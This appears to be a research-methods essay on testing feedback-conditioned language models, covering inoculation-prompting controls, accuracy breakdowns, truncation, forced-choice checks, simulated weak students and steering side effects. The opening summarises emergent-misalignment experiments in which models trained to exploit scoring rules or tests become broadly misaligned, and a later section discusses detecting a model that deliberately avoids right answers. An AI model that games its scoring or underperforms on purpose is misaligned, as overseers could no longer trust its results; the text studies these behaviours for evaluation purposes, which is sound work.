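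The researchers reproduced and extended seven setups from two earlier papers. Four involve emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour becomes harmful more broadly. For those four, "wanted" in the table just means the narrow behaviour in the training data. The last two columns give their own ratings of the evidence.

| Setup | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits | Rephrasing the inoculation prompt restored traits |
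|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait distillation | For example, French | For example, playfulness | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and all-caps | Either one | The other | No, opposite effect | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Giving bad advice | Broad misalignment | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Writing insecure code | Broad misalignment | Moderate | Strong |
| School of Reward Hacking | Exploiting the scoring rule | Broad misalignment | Moderate | Strong |
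| MBPP (programming problems) | Exploiting the tests | Broad misalignment | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Change My View (online debates) | Persuasiveness | Toxicity | Moderate | Inconclusive |

Irrelevant training prompts suppressed at least some traits in five of the seven setups. In a few experiments they worked as well as a real inoculation prompt, though the researchers couldn't predict which traits a given prompt would affect. For instance, when the model was trained on bad medical advice, a prompt giving it a chess player's persona partly suppressed broad misalignment but didn't stop the bad advice.

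In the Spanish and all-caps setup, irrelevant prompts had the opposite effect. The model was trained on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in all capitals, and the main test used general conversation. Irrelevant prompts made both traits carry over to conversation more strongly. On mathematics problems like those in training, both traits were close to their maximum with or without irrelevant prompts. A fixed pattern in training therefore doesn't always confine what the model learns. Riché and Warncke call the result surprising and don't have an explanation for it.

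Rephrasing also tested whether a model had attached its behaviour to one exact prompt, since thousands of different wordings should weaken that attachment. In two trait-distillation experiments, a single inoculation prompt almost eliminated the wanted trait at test time. Many rephrasings brought it back while the unwanted trait stayed suppressed. In most of the other setups, rephrasing brought back the unwanted trait too. Rephrasing may remove the effect of the fixed wording and also weaken the intended inoculation, and the experiments can't fully separate the two.

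*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* is also limited by its use of fairly weak models and one training run per data point, and many of the paired traits are related to each other. Some inoculation prompts asked for exactly the behaviour in the training data, which left the model little to learn. In the Change My View setup, the untrained model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness, compared with about 0.08 in the original paper. Riché and Warncke think inoculation prompting mostly works as intended when it works well, and that conditionalization explains part of the effect, more in some setups than in others.

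In the FCP test, every comment sits between the same markers, so the markers alone can't explain why accuracy differs between comments. Recurring phrases could explain it, because the four test comments came from the training data. Only paraphrase and negation tests would show whether the FCP responds to the comments' meaning. If a tester removes both the comment and its markers, a change in behaviour could come from the missing markers.

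Riché and Warncke recommend four controls, which apply to the FCP as follows.

- **Test without the patterns from training.** A tester could describe the desired answer in an ordinary sentence, with no markers.
- **Train a baseline with irrelevant prompts.** The RFT model could be trained again with an unrelated remark between the markers, to show what a fixed prefix does by itself.
- **Make the change from training to testing similar for every model.** Riché and Warncke suggest one system prompt for training the baseline, another for training with the intervention and a third for all testing. The FCP test didn't have this balance, because the FCP saw its familiar training format and Instruct saw a sentence that was probably new to it.
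- **Vary fixed text in the training data.** GPT-5-nano's comments already vary in wording, but the markers never change. Riché and Warncke warn that a model can attach behaviour to the tokens around a prompt even when the prompt itself varies.

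## Accuracy and response length as evidence of control

A base-model control or a placebo can show that a comment lowered a model's accuracy, but not what went wrong in the answers. A mathematics benchmark gives credit only if the model finishes its answer, the scoring software can find a final result in it, and that result is right. A comment could therefore lower the score without making the mathematics worse, if it made answers harder for the model to finish or for the software to read.

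### The factors behind an accuracy score

If unfinished and unreadable answers earn no credit, accuracy is a product:

accuracy = share of answers that finish × share of finished answers with a readable result × share of readable results that are correct

The table shows two ways to reach the FCP's 17.1% under the fully negative comment, with invented factors.

| Case | Finished | Readable, if finished | Correct, if readable | Accuracy | Of 500 answers |
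|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor mathematics | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 17.1% | 445 finished, 356 readable, 85 correct |
| Poor presentation | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 17.1% | 445 finished, 134 readable, 85 correct |

In the poor-presentation case, the mathematics is about as good as the base model's, which scored 63.8%, but most answers lack a result that the software can recognise. Luo and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, which fits both cases. The comparison with the base model is rough because its 63.8% also depends on how many of its answers the software could read, so its readable results may be right more often than that.

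A change in how a model formats its answers can account for most of a large change in accuracy. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, trained a multilingual model with GRPO, and its accuracy on MATH, the larger benchmark from which MATH500 comes, rose by 34.8 points. The share of answers with a boxed final result, the usual format for this benchmark, rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. Multiplying the rise in the share of boxed answers by their initial accuracy gives about 33 points, or 95% of the gain.

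That doesn't prove the model could already solve the extra problems. It may have left out the box mainly when it had no solution, and Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers to check. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also found that accuracy rose with the number of boxed answers. On MATH500, though, accuracy kept improving after most answers were boxed, which suggests some real progress in reasoning.

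Measured accuracy also depends on the rule the software uses to find the result in each answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three rules to the same 1,319 answers by Qwen3-8B to grade-school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each answer gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%. A looser search for phrases such as "final answer" gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic. Using one rule for every condition doesn't fully solve this problem, since a comment can change the format of the answers. For example, more than half of the FCP's answers under the fully negative comment contained code, and an answer that ends in a program may never state its result in the expected place.

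Prompt format can also change the baseline for judging the FCP. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scores only 40.0% on MATH500 when the questions come in a chat template, compared with the 63.8% that Luo and colleagues report for the same base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) finds that Qwen2.5 base models improve by about 60% without the template. That is roughly the ratio between the two scores, although they may differ for other reasons. With a baseline of 40.0% instead of 63.8%, 28.5 points of the FCP's accuracy gap would lie above the base model and 22.9 below it.

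Researchers were swapping a good label for a bad one and comparing scores before the FCP. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 70,000 user-shared conversations. About 6,000 came from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5, and each source had its own prefix. At test time, replacing the GPT-4 prefix with the GPT-3.5 one lowered the model's benchmark scores substantially. Other language models judged the benchmark answers, so a lower score could mean shorter or less polished answers as well as less accurate ones.

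### What to report for each factor

The simplest report counts each type of outcome under each condition. An accuracy score alone does not distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of 15 models on statistics exams, sorted multiple-choice responses into correct, incorrect, no conclusion and blank. Gemini 2.0 left 20.5% of its responses blank, while Grok 2-vision rarely failed to answer but was wrong 31.5% of the time.

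A tester should report the token limit and the truncation rate, which is the share of answers that reached the limit. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens, 59% of its answers were incomplete and accuracy was 51.6%. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% were incomplete and accuracy was 93.2%. Raising the limit to 4,096 changed seven of the 1,319 final answers. Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate sample of problems until truncation is close to zero and accuracy levels off.

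A token limit that suits one dataset may be too low for another. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off fewer than 1% of answers on MATH500 but up to 11% on AIME. A limit could also cut off more answers under one comment than under another on the same dataset, if the first comment makes answers longer. Truncation can have a large effect on accuracy. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) counted truncated answers as wrong when GPT-5 added binary numbers, and excluding them would have raised accuracy at some problem sizes by up to 58 points.

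The report should include the exact rule used to extract answers, the share of unreadable answers under each condition, and a check of the rule by human readers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes a manual check of 500 responses in which the software extracted an answer from 98.7%. Of the failures, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% had faults such as endless repetition. A comment like "incoherent and incomplete" might produce these same faults, so human readers should check responses from every condition.

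That study excluded unreadable responses from its accuracy figures. Doing the same in the FCP test would give the hypothetical poor-presentation case a score of 64% and hide that most users would get no clear answer. Reporting accuracy both with and without the unreadable responses avoids this.

Accuracy among readable answers is the closest of these measures to mathematical ability, but the comment also affects which answers are readable. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) compared four models on MATH500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored highest overall, at about 71%, but Qwen3-32B led with 86.7% on the problems that all four models finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson warn that accuracy on finished answers is biased upward, because models tend to finish easier problems.

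For the FCP, a fairer comparison would use only problems with a readable result under every comment. These problems would still be easier than average. A tester could recover some of the excluded problems by adding "The final answer is" to each incomplete response and letting the model continue.

### The forced-choice check

If the breakdown shows that most readable results are wrong, the model may have lost track of the problem, or it may have enough information to identify the right answer and avoid it. Multiple-choice questions can distinguish these explanations because they have a known chance level, and deliberate avoidance would score below it. On open-ended problems, random text and deliberate avoidance both score close to zero.

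Psychologists use the same idea to detect people who fake an impairment. *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. He was asked repeatedly which of two sets of coins was worth more, and he chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would choose wrong ten times in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so he must have known which set was worth more.

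With four options, random choices are right 25% of the time. If a model identifies and avoids the right answer on a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = (1 − k) × 25%

A score of 10% would imply that k is 60%. On 100 questions, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is 4.3 points, so 10% would be very unlikely by chance. An incoherent model that still picks a letter should score about 25%.

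A score near 25% doesn't rule out avoidance, though. In *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) studied a test in which many people who fake an impairment escape detection by answering at random. A model could produce the same pattern.

Scores can also fall below chance without any avoidance. Verma tested one model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote out its answers, but 21.1% with a scoring method that looked for the answer letter in the wrong position. The second score is almost three standard errors below 25%. Unreadable choices can also push a score below chance if they count as wrong. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the software couldn't extract a choice from 94.1% of a 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model's MMLU answers, compared with 1.2%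 for the 9-billion version. If 40% of a model's choices were unreadable and the rest were guesses, it would score 15%. The calculation should therefore use only readable choices, and the right answer should appear equally often in each position.

Tempting wrong options are harder to deal with, because the model may choose a mistake it habitually makes without having identified the right answer. The best safeguard is to use questions that the same model usually gets right after a placebo comment. If accuracy then fell from 80% after the placebo to 5% after the real comment, that would be strong evidence that the model was avoiding the right answers.

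This requirement rules out some convenient benchmarks. Luo and colleagues tested an FCP for general reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, and it scored 35.0% when conditioned on favourable comments. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew only about 13% of the answers. Deliberately getting those wrong and guessing the rest would lower its score to about 22%, which is hard to distinguish from the 25% expected from guessing on only 198 questions.

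Even with suitable questions, an unfavourable comment might have little effect on a choice between letters, because the FCP learned from comments on worked solutions. Recognising an answer can also be easier than producing it. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark about representing the past, reasoning models chose the true answer over a poor answer they had written themselves 71% to 84% of the time. A below-chance score would therefore show that the FCP can recognise right answers, but not that it could have worked them out.

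### Models that imitate weak students

Researchers who build simulated students for teacher training also need models that answer incorrectly when asked to. Ordinary prompting gives uneven results. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on grade-school problems, with instructions to answer as a student who is poor at mathematics. OpenAI's o1 stayed at 99% accuracy, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell by only 4.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 25 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 28.7.

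Style often changed when accuracy did not. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the contrast between o1's strong-student and weak-student answers at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. Senthil Kumar and colleagues noticed that models often made a mistake in character and then corrected it. A hesitant or disorganised answer is therefore weak evidence of a wrong result, so a tester has to measure both style and accuracy.

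Newer models have the same difficulty. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-397B to imitate individual students on a Brazilian science exam. The weakest third of the real students answered 22% of the questions correctly, but their simulated versions scored 78% to 83% with ordinary role-play prompts. On a set of third-grade mathematics problems, the simulated students scored too low, at about 50% compared with 83% for the real students. *StudentSim* (2026) describes both failures, in which simulators either solve problems beyond the student's level or overdo the imitation and miss problems the student would solve.

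Jiang and colleagues got closer by having the model predict, in the third person, where a particular student would go wrong. The weakest third then scored 15%. The FCP's training is similar in that it uses real wrong answers instead of a general description of failure. That may help explain why an unfavourable comment lowered the FCP's accuracy so much while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hardly changed.

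The kind of failure also matters. *SWIM* (2026) found that prompted models imitate weak writers mostly by making too many spelling and capitalisation errors. *PS²* (2026) instead fine-tuned a model to write coherent solutions with conceptual or procedural mistakes. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) sets the stricter goal of suppressing some skills while preserving others. Reading a sample of the FCP's wrong answers would show whether they contain recognisable mathematical mistakes or just disconnected text. Disconnected text might be the intended effect, since the comment asks for incoherence, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can tell good mathematics from bad.

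### What an average length conceals

The FCP's answers averaged 1,442 tokens under the fully negative comment, more than twice the 605 under the fully positive one. This could mean that the model rambled on every problem. It could also mean that most answers had an ordinary length and a few never stopped. Luo and colleagues' evaluation protocol cuts answers off at 8,192 tokens. If 11% of the answers reached that limit and the others averaged 605, the mean would be

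0.11 × 8,192 + 0.89 × 605 ≈ 1,440

This is a hypothesis. The paper gives no medians or truncation rates for the test, and the calculation assumes that it measured length in tokens and used the standard limit.

The hypothesis is plausible. Always choosing the most probable next token can trap a model in a loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found loops in every reasoning model it tested this way, although some instruction-tuned models barely looped. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), a model retrained to produce text byte by byte reached the length limit without giving a final answer in 34 of 198 responses on GPQA-Diamond, while the original model had no such failures. About half of the 34 responses repeated themselves endlessly, and the others kept reconsidering.

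Extra code is less likely to explain the FCP's long answers. Answers produced with the has-code comment contained even more code than those produced with the fully negative comment, but averaged only 659 tokens.

If the hypothesis is right, truncation could explain at most 11 of the 51.4 points between the two conditions, even if every unfinished answer would have been correct. Without any assumption about the other answers, the mean length of 1,442 still implies that at most 1,442 / 8,192, or 17.6%, of answers could have reached the limit, because no answer has a negative length. At least 33.8 points of the accuracy gap must therefore have another cause.

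Truncation might even be part of what the model learned. If GPT-5-nano described looping answers in the training data as "incoherent and incomplete", then the FCP was trained to loop after that comment. The tester would still want to know about truncation, because a model can loop without distinguishing right results from wrong ones.

Medians, full distributions and truncation rates would distinguish between the two explanations. Under the hypothesis, the median would be near 605, with a cluster of answers at 8,192. If the model rambled on most problems, the median would be much higher, with few answers at the limit. Doubling the limit would also test this. Endless loops would raise the mean to about 2,340, while answers that were merely long would finish and leave it almost unchanged.

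### Whether longer answers are more accurate

Length can also affect accuracy directly, because a model that works through more steps may solve more problems. A comment that asks for detail could therefore raise accuracy even if the model has learned nothing about correctness. The four FCP conditions show no sign of this, since the fully positive comment produced both the shortest answers and the highest accuracy.

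However, the fully positive comment praises conciseness as well as correctness, so it might have scored higher without the praise for conciseness. A tester could write four comments, each pairing "correct" or "incorrect" with "concise" or "detailed". Comparing "correct and concise" with "correct and detailed" would show the effect of the requested length, and comparing "correct" with "incorrect" at the same requested length would show the effect of asking for correctness.

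Comparing long and short answers within one condition is less reliable, because hard problems lead to both longer answers and more errors. Sampling several answers to each problem and comparing only answers to the same problem would reduce this bias.

Cutting answers to equal length is worse still. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 2,048 tokens lowered a Qwen model's average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. Two versions trained to reason briefly scored 61.0% and 62.3% at about the same average length. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that incomplete reasoning can be worse than none. With half the usual token allowance, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when its reasoning was cut short and 53% when it gave no reasoning.

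Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that 3% to 19% of problems went from right to wrong at some point as they raised the token limit, even when they counted only finished answers. They call this overthinking and argue that extra tokens can do harm, but small numerical differences between runs are a more likely cause. They always chose the most probable next token, so a higher limit shouldn't change an answer that had already finished. Verma found that changing one component of the software that runs a model altered the model's text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

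### "Concise" comments in online training

During the online training stage of an FCP, comments praising conciseness made answers shorter and destabilised the training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts its training text. This is the clearest evidence that length and correctness can conflict in an FCP.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop caused this. A request for concise reasoning leads to a short answer, GPT-5-nano generates feedback praising it as concise, and training on that pair makes the next answer even shorter.

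The FCP formula shows how quickly this could build up. In the simplest case, the same comment c comes before every answer and the model matches its target exactly in each round. After t online rounds, the probability of an answer is

P_t(o | x, c) ∝ P_ref(o | x) × P_env(c | x, o)^(t+1)

Each round multiplies the odds by the same factor again. Suppose GPT-5-nano is twice as likely to make the comment about a short answer as about a long one of equal quality. Offline training doubles the odds of the short answer, and each of five online rounds doubles them again, so they end up 2⁶, or 64, times what they were in the base model. Real training uses many comments and matches its target only roughly, so the effect would be less regular.

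The same process can raise accuracy, because GPT-5-nano is also more likely to label an answer correct when it is. A comment that praises both correctness and conciseness strengthens both, even if very short answers leave too little room for the reasoning. Luo and colleagues plotted length and loss with and without length-related comments, but not accuracy, so it isn't clear how much the shorter answers reduced it. Anyone who tests an FCP at several points in online training should keep the comment fixed and record median length along with accuracy, since answers labeled "concise" may be much shorter in later rounds.

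## Code use and style: intended effects and side effects

When the has-code comment preceded the problems, 74.3% of the FCP's answers contained program code. This should be the easiest kind of control to demonstrate, because a comment can name code in one word, unlike correctness or length. The size of the effect still depends on which condition the tester uses for comparison.

### The closest-matched comment

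| Has-code comment compared with | Code ratio | Accuracy | Average length | What else differs between the comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully positive | +51.6 points | −14.6 points | +54 | One praises concise reasoning, the other criticizes verbosity |
| Neutral | +28.0 points | −7.2 points | −63 | Small differences in wording |
| Fully negative | +18.7 points | +36.8 points | −783 | Almost everything |

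Isolating the effect of mentioning code requires two comments that are otherwise alike. The neutral comment comes closest, because it also calls the answer correct but verbose and doesn't mention code. The code ratio under it was 46.3%, 23.6 points higher than under the fully positive comment. Nearly half of the 51.6-point difference therefore appears without any mention of code. The better estimate of the intended effect is the remaining 28.0 points, which is still large.

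The measured side effects also depend on which comment is the baseline. The has-code comment made answers longer than the fully positive comment did, but shorter than the neutral one did. It also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points relative to the neutral comment, although both begin with "Correct". One possible reason is that the model couldn't run its programs and had to guess their output, as the paper doesn't describe a code interpreter.

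The two comments don't match perfectly, since the neutral one has 17 words, the has-code one has nine, and only the neutral one mentions logical flow. A tester could get a closer match by changing only one word, so that "superfluous code" becomes "superfluous algebra".

The has-code comment describes code that the solution didn't need, but the code ratio equally counts answers that rely entirely on a program. Deleting the code and checking whether a complete solution remains would measure the intended effect more exactly.

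### Following the data and following the words

The fully negative comment doesn't mention code either, but 55.6% of the answers under it contained some. An FCP should learn this apparent side effect if the answers that GPT-5-nano called incoherent often contained code.

A model *follows the data* if its answers under a comment have the same mix of attributes as the training answers that received comments like it. It *follows the words* if a comment changes only the attributes it names. When two attributes tend to occur together in the training data, a model can't fully follow both.

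The FCP's training data may have linked code to comments that don't mention it, because Luo and colleagues told GPT-5-nano not to mention anything like a "python snippet". The has-code comment shows that some comments still mentioned code, but many answers with code probably received comments that didn't. GPT-5-nano may have called such an answer "verbose" instead, which would help explain the 46.3% under the neutral comment.

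GPT-5-nano could have created other links itself. Its instructions were to use the correct final result only to judge correctness, not rigour, completeness or clarity. If it still rated the organisation of wrong answers more harshly, "disorganized" would partly mean "wrong", and the FCP would learn to associate the word with whatever else wrong answers tend to contain.

A tester can check whether the FCP follows the data by comparing its code ratio with that of the training answers:

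1. Run a code detector on every training answer.
2. Group the answers by the type of comment they received, such as "fully negative" or "correct but verbose", since few exact comments will occur often enough to analyse alone.
3. Calculate the code ratio in each group.
4. Give the FCP comments of each type on new problems from the same collection, sample its answers at random, and run the same detector on them.

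Random sampling matters in the last step because always choosing the most probable next token, as in the published test, can exaggerate a modest preference for code. That test also used MATH500 instead of problems from the training collection, so its 55.6% isn't directly comparable with a training ratio.

Suppose a new test with random sampling again found code in 55% of answers under fully negative comments. If 55% of the training answers with such comments contained code, the FCP would have matched its data. If only 30% did, the training data would not explain the other 25 points. If 80% did, the FCP would have only partly learned the association. The paper doesn't report these training ratios.

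Because the training answers are paired, a tester can also compare the code ratios of the correct and incorrect answers without the result being skewed by some problems inviting more code than others. If the incorrect answers contained more code, comments that usually accompany errors would also tend to come with more code.

Passing these checks would show that the training worked as designed, but users might still be unhappy. Someone who asks for a long explanation probably doesn't expect a program in almost half of the answers. More training on the same examples wouldn't fix this. The developer would have to change the data, for example by having GPT-5-nano mention code whenever an answer contains it, or by balancing the amount of code across types of comment.

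### Steering error and its two parts

A single attribute such as code can't show how much else a signal changes. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat several attributes together as coordinates in a space. They study requests to rewrite a text, where z₀ is the position of the original text, z* is the position the user wants, and ẑ is the position of the model's version. They define three measures, all of which are zero for a perfect rewrite:

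steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

miscalibration = (part of the error along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (part of the error at right angles to that direction) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot, relative to the change the user requested. Orthogonality measures how much of the actual change was perpendicular to the requested change.

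Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality. The user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality, but the model's version scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality.

- The output is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.4 too high on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41.
- The user requested a change of 0.4 and the model fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
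- The text moved 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality, a total distance of 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

The model did most of what the user wanted, but formality changed even more than difficulty did.

Orthogonality depends on the direction of the request, not its size, so a tester can use it for comments that set no numerical target. Suppose the has-code comment requests more code than in the neutral condition and no change in accuracy. The FCP's code ratio rose by 28.0 points and its accuracy fell by 7.2 points, so its orthogonality is 7.2 / √(28.0² + 7.2²) ≈ 0.25.

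This calculation uses averages over all the problems, which can hide changes that cancel out. If a comment added code to 100 answers and removed it from 100 others, the code ratio would stay the same. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each rewrite separately.

Orthogonality also depends on the scale used for each attribute. Going from the fully positive comment to the neutral one made the FCP's answers 117 tokens longer, which is the intended effect of "verbose", and raised the code ratio by 23.6 points. Orthogonality is 0.90 if a length range of 1,000 tokens counts as one unit, but 0.37 if the range is 200 tokens. A tester should therefore fix the scales in advance. Chang and colleagues set theirs so that the range from 0 to 1 covered the middle 95% of a collection of 8,303 texts.

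### How well models avoid unrequested changes

Chang and colleagues used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. They took 64 texts from sources such as news articles, novels and Reddit posts, and made 32 requests for each. Every request named three of the four attributes, in words such as "slightly longer" or "much more formal".

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing positions at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so the off-course movement was about as large as the movement along the requested line. A larger model mainly reduced miscalibration, which fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

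The orthogonality figure probably overstates side effects, meaning changes to attributes that the request didn't name. If a user asks for increases of 0.4 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality, and the model delivers 0.2 and 0.4, orthogonality is 0.6 even though nothing else changed. Each request names three attributes, so some of the 0.718 could come from wrong proportions like these. Reporting the change in the unnamed attribute separately would show how much.

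Other results do show that the attributes are linked. When a request mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make harder texts more formal. Its median steering error was 0.404 for requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions.

Chang and colleagues also examined whether the original texts could explain such links between attributes. They analysed rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B, controlling for the original text and the instruction. Many of the remaining correlations had the opposite sign to those in the original texts, so the model seems to introduce some of the links itself. The original texts don't represent the model's training data, so this result doesn't show whether the model follows that data.

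They then tried three ways to improve Llama-3.1-8B. More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to as low as 0.444 but left orthogonality high, even with an instruction not to change anything else. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, the median error was 0.404, lower than any model they tested achieved with one attempt, so the model can produce better rewrites but rarely does. Beyond four attempts, each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

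The third method was reinforcement learning, in a simpler setting with two attributes and one requested change at a time. The table gives averages.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
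| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error made the model much better at delivering the requested change but did not improve orthogonality. The original model's low orthogonality figure is partly misleading, because the model copied the text in 13.2% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. The trained model never did this. Similarly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's code ratio was always zero in the FCP test, so comments had no side effects on it but did not control it either.

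Chang and colleagues also report that training reduced the gap in orthogonality scores between requests that move two attributes in the same direction and requests that move them in opposite directions from 0.114 to 0.005. The gap shrank mainly because scores for same-direction requests got worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.322, while scores for opposite-direction requests improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

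### Side effects on abilities and on other attributes

Orthogonality treats every unrequested change alike, whether or not it does any harm. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measure harm instead. Their test suite, SteerScope, mainly covers activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it generates text. For each of 500 concepts, they scored how clearly the answers expressed the concept, and they used 11 other measures to look for damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities. The overall side effect is the average loss:

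composite side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

Each d is the loss on one measure as a fraction of that measure's full range, and an improvement counts as a negative loss.

Across 23 methods and two Gemma models, no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without a larger composite side effect. For example, a method called A-PSR raised the 9-billion-parameter model's expression score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. Stronger steering generally did more damage, so a fair comparison between methods has to hold the intended effect constant. Similarly, for an FCP, a tester comparing the has-code comment with an ordinary request for code should word the request so that both produce a similar code ratio before comparing accuracy.

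An average loss of 0.12 could mean a 12-point loss on every measure, or a 33-point loss on four measures and none on the other seven. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of averaging with a million random sets of weights. Prompting almost always kept its position when the weights were fairly even, but when a few measures received most of the weight, some other method beat it on both counts in 8% to 11% of draws. The loss on each measure should therefore appear alongside the average.

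SteerScope also shows that testing only on familiar prompts can understate side effects. For 13 methods on the smaller model, Yang and colleagues compared English prompts with prompts in four other languages. With the non-English prompts, the concepts usually appeared in the answers about as strongly, but for 11 of the 13 methods the answers lost more relevance to the question.

For attributes like code, which are neither good nor bad in themselves, a measure of change is more suitable than a measure of loss. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, use one called cross-attribute interference. It is the average absolute change, in percentage points, of every attribute that the tester did not try to change:

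interference = average of |score with steering − score without steering|

The scores are a classifier's confidence that a text has the attribute. Zhou and colleagues worked with diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. On one small model, steering with constant strength caused interference of up to 57 points. Concentrating the steering on the steps where the attribute forms reduced the maximum to 33 points. On the three other models, this advantage was smaller or reversed.

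Averaging can hide a large side effect here as well. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered another small model towards positive sentiment. At the strongest setting, its sentiment score rose from 29.0% to 88.5%, but its formality score also rose, from 57.7% to 94.5%, and its sports-topic score fell from 20.3% to 17.5%. The interference is the average size of the two unintended changes, (36.8 + 2.8) / 2 = 19.8 points, which is about half of the change in formality.

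Interference also can't be negative, so random variation alone will produce a positive score. A tester can estimate the size of this effect by measuring interference between two sets of answers generated without steering. For an FCP, these could be two sets of answers sampled under the same comment.

### Checking the code detector

All of these measures depend on recognising the attribute correctly, but Luo and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether a response contained code. A simple detector might search for the marks that usually surround a block of code, but it would miss code without them. If it searched instead for typical programming words, such as "import" and "print", it could mistake ordinary English for code. Some problems in the MATH collection also include diagrams written in a drawing language, so an answer that repeats the problem might count as containing code.

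Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's code ratio of zero suggests that the detector rarely mistakes ordinary solutions for code. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of them, it should have flagged about 20 of that model's 2,000 answers. But the FCP's answers may look different, so the false alarm rate may not be the same for them, and the zero ratio doesn't measure how often the detector misses real code.

Missed code distorts the comparison most when the detector misses it more often under one comment than another. Suppose the detector found all the code under the has-code comment but missed a fifth of the answers with code under the neutral one. The true neutral ratio would then be 46.3% / 0.8 = 57.9%, and the matched difference would shrink from 28.0 to 16.4 points. Truncation could cause this, since a rule that requires both the start and the end of a code block would miss a block that the length limit cuts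 off.

Length can also affect the code ratio even when the detector makes no mistakes. A single line of code is enough for a response to count as containing code, and a longer response has more chances to include one. The FCP's answers under the fully negative comment were about twice as long as under the neutral one, which might account for some of their higher code ratio. Reporting the proportion of each response that consists of code would help show whether length has this effect.

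The best way to check the detector is to have human readers label a random sample of responses from every condition, without knowing which comment came before each one. The sample should include responses in which the detector found no code. The tester can then report the detector's misses and false alarms separately for each condition.

Even an accurate readability formula may not measure how hard a text is to read. After reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues' model made one news text less formal by adding phrases such as "totally getting roasted". Few readers would find the new vocabulary harder, but the text's measured reading difficulty rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6 because the formula counts words per sentence and the added phrases made the sentences longer.

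### Language models as judges

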